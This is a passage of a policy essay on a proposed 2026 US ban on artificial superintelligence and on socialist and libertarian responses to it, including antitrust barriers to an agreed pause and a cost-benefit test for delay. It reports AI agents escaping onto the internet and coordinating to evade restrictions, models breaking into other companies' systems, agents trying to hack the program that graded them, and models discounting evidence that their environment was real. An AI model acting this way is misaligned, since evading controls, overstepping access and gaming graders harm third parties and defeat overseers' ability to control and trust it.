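The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, and the first became narrower before the bill was introduced. According to the official summary of 3 September, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would have banned any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That was a low bar. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement, and the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. The bill as introduced covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, as Stan (2026) reports in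 *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Which systems it covers still depends heavily on which humans they are compared with, because a current model can outdo the average person at many tasks without outdoing the best specialist.

The second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whatever its aims. It describes the feared outcome well but would be hard to apply, because nobody can safely test for that ability directly. A regulator would have to infer it from lesser abilities.

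The bill therefore also prohibits certain "precursor" traits, which it defines as characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe several of the six that it lists. They include the capacity to:

- automate AI research and development, or greatly accelerate it;
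- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

Nobody, inside a company or outside it, could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. This is probably the most important part of the bill, because it would apply at once. The sponsors say that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. If so, frontier companies already have systems that the bill would outlaw. Libertarian critics treat this as a drafting error. Someone who wants to stop before superintelligence arrives might think the line is in the right place, but then "ban superintelligence" is a misleading description of the policy. Deception is an especially broad trait, since any model that can write a convincing lie arguably has it. Developers do not know how to remove that ability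 without harming the model's other language skills.

The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice that, so the threshold is close to the limit proposed in the 2023 letter. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so its length would depend partly on how quickly a president chose to hire people. Casar stresses that the bill would not pause all AI, and says he is excited about medical breakthroughs.

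After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit plans before starting development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. The department, advised by a board of experts, would monitor systems throughout their existence and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the criminal penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Reason, they cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

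The department would work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide, and the September summary also mentions export controls. The domestic pause would not depend on such an agreement. Casar acknowledges that people in the industry and elsewhere object to this.

| | March moratorium | September ban |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits, permanently; other advanced AI, temporarily |
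| What ends the temporary part | Laws on safety, workers' gains and data centres | A staffed department with safety rules |
| Other countries | No AI hardware without comparable laws | Diplomacy toward a worldwide ban |
| Present status | Introduced, not passed | Introduced, not passed |

Neither bill had much chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress, and both lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that lawmakers had struggled to agree on even less sweeping rules. Some people who worry about superintelligence also had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking the subject seriously but called for a more measured approach. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only recursive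 self-improvement, and thought it might attract Republican votes. Its drafters would have to write a new definition because, according to Reason, the September bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

### Machines and oligarchs

In a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says the September bill is meant to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". The phrase identifies two problems, oligarchs' power over AI and machines beyond human control, and a person can believe in either without the other.

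The case for a halt rests on the risk of losing control of AI. If billionaire ownership were the only problem, the obvious remedies would be taxes, unions, competition law or public ownership, none of which requires a halt. But a machine that nobody can control is dangerous whoever owns it. As evidence of this danger, the press release says that companies had admitted their models broke into other firms' systems, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than a thousand of its agents had got onto the internet and were coordinating to evade its restrictions.

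Sanders's criticism of oligarchs explains why he wants to use the law. Someone who accepts that AI is dangerous might still trust the companies to manage the danger, since their leaders say they are worried too. Sanders answers that the companies have already promised to stop and have not done so. Meta and OpenAI had said they would halt development if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Anthropic's six-week training delay in November is a partial counterexample, but it came after the bill and was very small compared with what Sanders proposed. His criticism is also a reason for the public to decide even if the companies turn out to be competent, since he does not want "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" to decide humanity's future.

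Under the March bill, building could resume only after workers had gained a share of the wealth. The pause in the September bill depends on safety rules alone, though the oligarchs still appear in the speeches. Sanders had addressed wealth in a separate bill in June, which proposed a public investment fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. This separation probably made the September bill easier to support for people who fear extinction but are not socialists. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who said, speaking for himself, that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

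### Profit as the uncontrolled optimiser

The socialist argument is less personal than calling someone an oligarch, and harder to answer. The word "oligarch" suggests that the trouble is a few bad people.

1. Building frontier AI costs so much that companies need outside investors, who expect a return.
2. A company that slows down to be careful risks losing customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't.
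3. The companies that stay at the frontier are therefore the ones that race, whatever their owners believe.
4. Nobody inside this process can stop it alone, so the pursuit of profit is itself a powerful system beyond anyone's control.

The idea is much older than AI. Marx wrote in *Capital* that competition forces its laws on individual capitalists from outside, regardless of their good or ill will. Capitalists in the AI industry largely agree with him on this point, as Amodei's essay and the employees' July statement show. For example, people who left OpenAI partly over safety concerns founded Anthropic, which they intended to be more careful, and five years later it was one of the leaders of the AI race.

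The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), an essay for the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*, that socialists should take existential risk seriously. He wrote that AI's current harms and the catastrophe people fear later both stem from companies competing for profit, so the left need not choose which to worry about. Profit affects what companies build as well as how fast they build it. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Such a system could replace an employee and is worth far more than one that only gives advice, but it is also harder to supervise because it acts by itself.

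Ted Chiang, the science-fiction writer, drew a different lesson from the same comparison in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He cited Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. Chiang observed that technology companies already pursue growth this way, with no regard for the consequences. He suggested that their executives imagine superintelligence as a ruthless monopolist because that is the kind of intelligence they know. His essay therefore gives socialists a reason to suspect that the fear of superintelligence, which Lovely's essay supports, is a projection.

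The comparison between a company and a misaligned AI is good up to a point. Both pursue a measurable target that stands in for what people want, and both resist interference. But companies consist of people, who can refuse orders, resign or talk to the press. A company also needs customers and workers, so it gains nothing by killing everyone. A misaligned superintelligence would have neither limit. As companies replace employees with AI, though, fewer people are in a position to refuse, and the company becomes more like the machine in Chiang's essay.

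### Does ownership settle the technical question?

Chiang's comparison does not make the technical danger less real. Why companies build AI recklessly is a separate question from why a system might have the wrong aims, and training can give a model the wrong aims no matter who owns the computers. Similarly, profit explains why a manufacturer might rush a car to market with poor brakes, but an engineer still has to find out why the brakes fail, and they would fail for a nationalised manufacturer too. Executives might well be projecting when they imagine a ruthless AI, but OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face.

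Public ownership could still reduce the danger by removing some of the pressure to rush. A single public developer would have no domestic rival to beat and no shareholders to satisfy. It could share safety research freely and could halt development. But history gives little reason to think that public owners are careful by nature. Governments didn't need a profit motive to pursue the nuclear arms race. Sanders fears an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, according to Roll Call, and Chernobyl was a state-run plant. Soviet officials knew of a flaw in the reactor's control rods before the accident and had not properly warned the operators.

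Competition between states would also continue after nationalisation. In the week Sanders introduced his bill, President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A publicly owned American laboratory under Trump would presumably have raced to build it. Public ownership would remove the pressure that socialists describe only if it came with an international agreement, and with such an agreement governments could restrain private companies as well.

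If competition is what makes AI companies reckless, a private monopoly would solve much of the problem, but few socialists would welcome one. Their case against private ownership therefore needs a further premise about who gains and who loses. The owners of a successful AI company collect most of the profit while everyone shares the risk of extinction, so the owners, even of a monopoly, will accept more risk than the public would. Public ownership corrects this imbalance only if the people who own the system are the people it endangers. An American public company would not meet that condition, because it would be accountable to only about 340 million of the eight billion people at risk.

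Sanders's June proposal might even make the public less cautious. If his fund held shares in AI companies, Americans would profit when those companies grew, and a pause would cost them money. Alaskans receive a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and it has not made them want to stop drilling. Sharing the gains is a good answer to inequality, but it works against a pause unless a separate body, with no stake in the profits, decides on safety. Congress made a similar separation for nuclear power in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry.

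### Karpf's objection

People can object to owners' power over AI without wanting to abolish private ownership. David Karpf, who studies politics and the media at George Washington University, asks why the head of the leading company should set the pace for everyone. Slowing the race benefits whichever company is ahead, especially if it helps write the rules.

Karpf's objection would stand even if Amodei is entirely sincere, because an executive with duties to investors can't be a neutral judge of how cautious the world can be. Casar makes a similar point when he says that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". Amodei's November principles partly address this objection, since they would be binding law. But until Congress acts, Anthropic alone decides how long to wait before it uses a new model for research, and it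 chose 14 days.

The objection is about who sets the pace, and it leaves open what the pace should be. A legislature could hear all the evidence and decide to go faster. For someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, a democratic decision to build it is hardly better than a corporate one. Sanders avoids this difficulty by assuming the public would choose to stop.

### Disagreements on the left

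Many on the left think Sanders has conceded too much to the companies. Emily Bender, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in *The AI Con* (2025) that those who promise paradise from AI and those who predict doom both assume the machines are, or soon will be, immensely powerful. They argued that both groups also draw attention away from the people who profit from selling the machines.

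This criticism works quite well against the March bill. Its findings would have Congress endorse, as evidence, Musk's claim that AI and robots "will replace all jobs" and the prediction by the head of Microsoft AI that most white-collar work will be automated within 12 to 18 months. These warnings are also what a salesman would tell investors. The criticism works less well against the September bill, because its sponsors rely on actual break-ins. That bill would also forbid companies to build the product they are supposedly advertising, which would be unusual for hype.

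Michael Albert, a co-founder of the left-wing *Z Magazine*, has argued for stopping AI. A socialist can want that without expecting machines to rebel. An AI that did exactly what its owners asked could still take over teaching, writing, diagnosis and design, leaving people with fewer things to do that they find worthwhile. Strikes would also lose their force, because workers can win concessions only while employers need their labor. On this view, a successfully aligned AI might be worse for workers than an unreliable one, and a pause would still be needed even if safety research succeeded. The argument's weakness is that a complete halt would also give up AI's potential to relieve people of dangerous or tedious work and help cure diseases.

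An older socialist tradition places more hope in machines. Oscar Wilde wrote in *The Soul of Man under Socialism* (1891) that machinery should do all the dull and unpleasant work so that people could be free, and that it made them poor only because one man owned it. Aaron Bastani updated the idea in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019). People who share this hope should be wary of a pause, because delay prolongs unnecessary work. They would also dislike the part of the March bill that seeks to prevent job displacement. Wilde wanted machines to displace workers, provided that the displaced shared the wealth. The bill seeks both to protect jobs and to share the wealth, perhaps because few voters worried about losing their jobs would trust Congress to give them a share.

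Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, thinks socialists are mistaken to hope they can take over AI and put it to better use. In *Socialism After AI* he objects to treating technology as a neutral tool that works the same way whatever kind of society builds it. If he is right, public ownership would come too late, because the pursuit of profit has already influenced which data companies collect, which tasks they automate and how much they centralise computing. A government that nationalised OpenAI would inherit a system designed to replace workers and keep customers paying.

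Morozov's point is an argument against simply transferring ownership, but it doesn't obviously support a pause. Developers might need to experiment to learn how to build a different kind of AI, and a freeze on large models would leave the existing designs in place. His point could support a pause in which public laboratories tried out alternatives while commercial development was on hold. Neither of Sanders's bills provides for that. The March bill would make companies share what they earn from AI, and the September bill would make them ask permission to build it, but both leave the design of the technology to the companies.

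## Libertarian objections to the slowdown of 2026

Sanders and Casar would make companies get government permission to build advanced AI, and libertarians object to requiring permission at all. In the autumn of 2026, libertarians faced two proposals: the ban in Congress and the industry's own call for a slower pace. Most rejected both, with arguments that vary considerably in quality.

### Replies from Cato and *Reason*

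The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, began objecting in August, after Sanders wrote to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google asking for a pause. He cited the summer's break-ins and a Stanford team's use of AI to create new viruses. In *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, Londoño (2026) answered that testers at Anthropic and Meta had given their models internet access by mistake, so the fault lay with people rather than with rogue AI. Londoño granted that the attack on Hugging Face was a stronger case, because OpenAI's model went further than its testers intended, but argued that attackers with weaker models and more labour might have found the same weaknesses. Defenders therefore need the best models available, on this view, and a pause would let attackers catch up. Londoño also noted that the Stanford viruses kill bacteria, including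 some that have evolved resistance to natural viruses.

Later evidence has weakened the claim about testing errors. In September Anthropic published its own review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, and judged that its models had misbehaved, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A badly configured test explains how the models reached the internet but not why they carried on. The point about defenders is stronger, because a pause that bound only American companies would stop their best models from improving while criminals and foreign developers improved theirs. But the pause would also give defenders time to repair the flaws that existing models can find, a benefit Londoño doesn't count.

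Two days after Amodei's September essay, Huddleston (2026) argued in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, written for Cato, that there are better ways to balance the risks than shutting down innovation. On the same day, Tosin Akintola wrote in the libertarian magazine Reason that AI executives who want a slowdown could simply slow down. Akintola also doubted that Amodei's embedded evaluators could be neutral. Amodei had compared them to bank supervisors, who are federal employees, and Akintola found it hard to imagine an independent agency in current American politics.

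Some other replies addressed the mood behind the calls for regulation. In *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, Schlott (2026) was suspicious of any issue on which everyone suddenly becomes populist and passionate. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, written for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, Pethokoukis (2026) traced calls for a permanent ban to a dislike of the disruption market capitalism brings. Even if both are right about people's motives, the danger could still be real. Cato's writers also don't all oppose rules. In *The AI Future*, published in February, Frazier (2026) had called for "iterative governance" that respects rights and avoids the extremes of doom and delirium.

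### Sacks's offer

David Sacks, a technology investor, was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers. In August he accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are known for slow bureaucracy. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

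When the September essay appeared, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he wrote that these companies are the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid superintelligence is for them to "agree not to build it". But he told them to stop seeking an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and an approval system that would override product liability. He also questioned the independence of METR, the testing organisation.

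Sacks relies on liability because it doesn't require anyone to predict the future. A company that sells a dangerous product pays for the harm. The European Union is strengthening this kind of rule. From 9 December 2026 it treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims won't have to prove that the maker was careless. (The EU also regulates AI in advance, through its AI Act, which Sacks would not want to copy.)

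Liability works poorly for very large harms, though. A company can't pay more than it owns, so a disaster that costs ten times its value hurts it no more than one that bankrupts it, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy, in which courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Companies would then pay for some of the danger before a catastrophe happened. Adding a rule like this would make Sacks's position considerably stronger.

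Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes another problem with Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily. Each company might prefer a general slowdown to a race, but each does best by racing while the others hold back. A company can do a little alone, as Anthropic did with its training delay in November, but this gains the world very little time. The usual solution to a prisoner's dilemma is a binding agreement, but Sacks told the companies to agree while opposing the exemption that might make their agreement legal.

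### Why an agreed slowdown may be illegal

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why Anthropic's lawyers might advise against this. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against their harms, but condemn a few kinds *per se*, without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are among those few, and competitors who promise not to develop or release new products are, in form, limiting output.

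Even under the rule of reason, a safety defence might fail. An association of engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good, and judges would not consider the argument that it was too dangerous for one industry. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, which fall mostly on people who never bought the product.

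The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals carry on |
| Each company contracts separately with a shared auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses | Moderate | One company's failed test still stops another's work |
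| The companies sign a formal agreement | High | A court might condemn it automatically |

Companies can trust a pause only if it includes firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating. Those features would also prove to a court that an agreement exists.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* built their case almost entirely from public statements. Amodei had written that certain conversations about safety would need a narrow waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the three laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had by then spent some weeks working together. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver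 as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's remark as evidence of intent. They don't allege that the fears about safety are fake. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) identifies the alleged victims as paying subscribers, whose products would improve more slowly.

These are allegations, and executives who praise the same idea in public haven't necessarily agreed to anything. In mid-September the companies had not settled what "pacing" meant. But such a case can take years to win, a company that loses must pay triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue regardless of the federal government's position. Felstead suggests that federal agencies publish guidance on safety agreements or, better, that Congress require companies to stop at defined levels of danger. Companies that stopped because a statute required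 it would not be conspiring. If Congress enacted Amodei's November principles, they would largely avoid the antitrust problem but create much of the approval system that Sacks opposes.

Many libertarians object to antitrust law itself because it forbids voluntary contracts. By that standard, AI companies should be free to agree to slow down, and their customers free to buy from someone else. A libertarian who holds this view can't easily object that such an agreement would create a cartel. Someone who opposes both an antitrust waiver and a statute requiring a slowdown leaves companies only the option of slowing down alone, which does the least good.

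### Bootleggers and Baptists

Sacks's remark about a cartel is a version of the capture argument, which the economist Bruce Yandle put in its best-known form in 1983. Many American towns and states had laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited from having no legal competition one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping them, without the two groups needing to conspire or even speak to each other.

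Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm, a16z, invests in AI companies, applied the "Bootleggers and Baptists" account of regulation to AI in a 2023 essay for the firm. He wrote that the Baptists, who sincerely believe regulation is needed, are often naive, and that the bootleggers, who profit from it, usually win. After the financial crisis of 2008, for example, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail". Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, and those banks later became much larger. Andreessen expected AI regulation to end the same way, with a cartel of large companies. He also counted paid AI safety researchers among the bootleggers.

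In 2026, critics of Amodei pointed to Anthropic's commercial interests. The *Washington Examiner*'s *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that more regulation would entrench the company and undermine its competitors. In *Reason*, Akintola pointed out that Anthropic was about to go public, as Karpf did from the left, adding that it boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. Cato's podcast *AI Must We Act Now* asked more generally whether politicians can ever steer a new technology without protecting the largest existing companies.

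Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University who usually favours markets over regulators, has replied that the regulatory capture argument doesn't fit a pause. Bootleggers wanted a law that closed their competitors' shops, whereas a pause on frontier AI would block the leading companies' own next products. The small firms that regulation supposedly keeps out don't train frontier models.

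I think this is mostly right, but a company can still gain from a halt that binds its rivals too. It could keep selling its existing models while saving the billions it would have spent training new ones, which is close to the harm that the plaintiffs in *Buist* allege. The capture argument applies better to pacing than to a pause, because Anthropic can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a start-up can. Legislators can reduce this problem by applying the duties only to the most capable models, which would exempt start-ups until they reach the frontier.

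Andreessen's reasoning also applies to investors like him, who profit when AI companies face few rules. Libertarian writers who sincerely value freedom give politicians a respectable reason not to regulate. Yandle's theory explains why a rule has supporters, but not whether the rule is good. For example, bootleggers profited when liquor stores closed on Sundays, but that doesn't show whether the closures reduced drunkenness.

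### Who can measure the risk?

Another objection is that officials may not know enough, even if everyone is sincere. In *Half the public wants to pause AI*, a response to a poll that found wide support for a pause, Ibrahim (2026) asks why regulators should be able to measure catastrophic risk if even AI companies struggle to. The idea owes a lot to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that useful knowledge is scattered among many people and that prices combine it better than a central planner could.

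This is a good argument against letting an official guess the right pace. Regulators know less about a model than the people who trained it, and a technical threshold can be out of date before a law takes effect. But regulators don't always have to measure the risk themselves. Drug companies run their own trials, and officials judge whether the results are good enough. A company may also know about a danger and go ahead anyway because its rivals will. And companies sometimes know little about their own systems, as OpenAI's slowness to notice its agents' escape suggests. Londoño attributes the other break-ins to testers setting up the tests wrongly, which is little reason to leave all the testing to companies.

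Hayek saw the price system as the solution to scattered knowledge, but prices are not much use for judging the risk of extinction. The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who fear AI to make forecasts that someone could invest on. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that most of the investment advice he has had from such people was to buy, starting with Nvidia. They expect AI to become extremely valuable and also think it has some chance of killing everyone. A person who bet on extinction and won could never collect, so high share prices are little evidence of how likely it is.

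Andreessen made a related complaint in 2023, that fear of AI is unscientific because nobody says what would prove it false. No experiment can safely test the final step of the argument, human extinction. But earlier steps can be tested, such as the prediction that capable systems will resist controls that stand between them and a goal. Andreessen predicted the reverse, writing that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and would no more come to life than a toaster. But AI systems can work against controls without being alive, as OpenAI's agents did when they tried to break into the program that graded them.

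Uncertainty is not a reason to go ahead either, because if neither companies nor governments can measure the risk, nobody can know that it is small enough to accept.

### A ban on AI already in use

Del Schlangen's more specific objection to the September bill, in Reason, concerns the "precursor" trait of being able to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Schlangen says people could debate whether this counts as "greatly", but "automate" has no such qualifier, so the bill would outlaw current models as its own sponsors describe them.

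Schlangen reads the text correctly. Since the penalties also cover recklessness, a cautious company would probably withdraw a useful product rather than argue in court about what "automate" means.

This reflects a more general objection, that the bill restricts systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Libertarians usually prefer to let people act and to punish those who hurt others. But many countries forbid even careful private citizens to keep nerve gas, because a single mistake could kill thousands. Nerve gas has almost no peaceful use, so a ban gives up little. A company can use an AI model's ability to find software flaws to protect its own systems as well as to attack someone else's, however, so a ban on dangerous AI abilities has to give up some valuable ones.

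Drafters could fix much of this overbreadth. Casar's "skinny bill" would cover fewer systems if its drafters could distinguish AI building its own successor from a programmer using AI to write code. The overbreadth argument is therefore strong against the September text but does little to rule out a narrower ban.

### Surveillance and world government

Even a perfectly drafted American law would leave other countries free to continue developing AI. On 23 September, the day the bill entered Congress, President Javier Milei of Argentina, who calls himself an anarcho-capitalist, invited AI companies to his country in a speech to the UN General Assembly. He promised light regulation, tax benefits and "limited liability" for companies that operate with AI agents, according to CNN Chile's *Milei promete ante la ONU poca regulación y beneficios fiscales* (2026). Política Argentina's *Milei desafió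 las regulaciones sobre IA* (2026) reports his remark that prudence does not mean fear. Perfil's *Milei cuestionó los controles a la IA* (2026) notes that Argentina was debating a bill on automated companies while other speakers at the UN discussed AI's risks. Milei also called the UN "a useless organisation", according to Punto Biz's *Milei tildó a la ONU de "inútil"* (2026).

Milei and Sacks both oppose regulating AI in advance, but they disagree about liability. Sacks trusts companies to be careful because they must pay for the damage they do, while Milei offers to limit what they might have to pay. Limited liability normally protects a company's owners rather than the company, but a company made up of AI agents may own little that a court could seize.

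Milei's offer also shows why a halt would need to cover the whole world. Developers could move to any country that welcomed them and had enough electricity and chips. Other governments would have to tolerate this or stop it, and libertarians fear the measures needed to stop it.

Nick Bostrom describes the extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Even if only one person in a million wanted to use one, cities would not survive. Bostrom argues that a civilisation in that position would need extremely effective policing to prevent attacks, and global governance to stop states from destroying each other.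 He imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. He doesn't recommend building it now, and acknowledges that such powers could lead to a catastrophe.

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, considers this kind of reasoning itself the danger. In lectures and interviews in 2024 and 2025, he warned that fear of catastrophe, including catastrophe from AI, could persuade people to accept a totalitarian world government. He puts this in Christian terms, describing an Antichrist who comes to power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising peace and safety. The warning sits awkwardly with his role as a co-founder of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces. Bostrom and Thiel agree that some technologies might be impossible to contain without an extraordinarily powerful state, but Thiel fears such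 a state more than he fears the technologies.

Training a frontier AI model in 2026 takes far more specialised chips and electricity than anyone has at home. Inspectors could therefore monitor data centres without listening to anyone's conversations, much as they monitor uranium enrichment plants. But as algorithms improve, they would have to watch smaller and more ordinary computers. This makes the surveillance objection fairly weak against a pause of a year or two, stronger the longer a halt lasts, and very strong against a permanent ban. The September bill already goes some way towards policing ordinary computers by forbidding people to possess a prohibited system, which could make a criminal of someone who had merely downloaded a model.

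Abuse of power at home is a more immediate worry than world government. David Krueger, who founded the organisation Evitable to end the race to superintelligence, would rely mainly on governments for enforcement, according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. Those governments also want AI for their own armies and police. Akintola cites the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would let the secretary of homeland security slow or shut down AI systems the government deems powerful. An administration could use this power against a company that had annoyed it. Courts and expiry dates would help, but a government could also gain power if AI development were not paused and it became the first to control a superintelligence.

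### The price of a year's delay

Libertarians also object that people will die if AI is delayed. Londoño says a pause would stop progress in medicine and farming. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have delayed most other technologies. Amodei takes this objection seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

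A simple test sets these losses against the danger. Delay is worth it if

*fall in the probability of catastrophe × loss in a catastrophe > benefits forgone*

Suppose that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and that in each year of delay 5 million people die whom AI would have saved. The second figure is only an illustration, equal to about a twelfth of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year. Dividing 5 million by 8 billion gives 0.000625, so a one-year delay saves more lives on average than it loses if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.0625 percentage points, or one in 1,600. Someone who thought that a year of safety work would cut the risk from 10% to 9.9% should accept the delay.

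| Assumptions | Break-even fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One-year delay, 5 million lives forgone | 0.0625 |
| Two-month delay at the same yearly rate | about 0.01 |
| Ten-year delay at the same yearly rate | 0.625 |
| One-year delay, if AI would prevent all 60 million deaths | 0.75 |
| One-year delay, counting 80 billion present and future people | about 0.006 |
| One-year delay that adds a 0.1-point risk of a tyranny as bad as extinction | 0.1625 |

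People dispute every input. The most important is how much delay lowers the risk, if at all. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. If he is right, a year's delay helps only if developers use the time well. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) denies that self-improving software leads to an all-powerful system, so on its view a delay would remove little risk. A pause could even raise the risk if it handed the lead to less careful developers, and then no delay would pass the test.

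Extinction would be a greater loss if future generations count, which favours delay. Counting years of life instead of lives also favours delay, because diseases mostly kill older people while extinction would kill everyone. The harm from delay is uncertain. Existing models would remain in use during a pause, and new drugs would still need trials, so a year's delay to AI might delay cures by less than a year. But the losses from slower economic growth compound, and could outweigh the deaths in any one year.

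People also disagree about whether too much caution can be corrected. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* includes the argument that people who wait too long have a thousand years to change their minds, whereas people who fail at alignment are dead. This assumes that people can end a pause, but *Bostrom Goes Unheard* also sets out the worry that after too strong a reaction, people might not build advanced AI for a very long time and would lack its help against other existential risks.

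With the illustrative figures, a one-year pause breaks even if it reduces the risk by one in 1,600, a threshold so low that the benefits of AI rarely decide the matter. Opponents have to argue that a pause would reduce the risk by less than that, or that it would create new dangers that outweigh the reduction. The arguments about foreign rivals and state power do this, so libertarians gain more from making them than from listing the cures that a pause would postpone. Advocates of a pause also face a difficulty, because nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to detect a change of one in 1,600. They also have to repeat the test each year, and the tenth year of a pause will probably reduce the risk less than the first.

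### Libertarian arguments for limits

Libertarianism doesn't entitle people to endanger others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick, its most influential academic philosopher, allowed a state to prohibit some activities that only might hurt someone, provided that the people disadvantaged by the prohibition are compensated. A company that might kill everyone is imposing a risk on billions of people who never consented to it. If the risk is substantial, libertarian theory itself gives a reason to restrict the company, and the disagreement with Sanders is then about how large the risk is and what powers the enforcer should have.

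Some libertarian-leaning technologists accept limits, including Jack Dorsey, who co-founded Twitter and has long supported decentralised technology. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a more detailed position. He favours "defensive accelerationism", or speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone central control, such as better computer security and vaccines.

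In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin proposed starting with liability for those who use, deploy and develop AI. If that wasn't enough, he wanted governments to have a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need new digital signatures every week from several international bodies to keep running. The signatures would work for all the chips or none, so nobody could use the system to shut down only a rival's chips.

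This mechanism partly addresses the libertarian fear of state power, because it gives officials one switch and very little discretion. However, chip makers would have to build it into their hardware before anyone needed it, and it would not affect chips already in use or chips that a government made for itself.

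## The New Delhi summits and the developmentalist case for access

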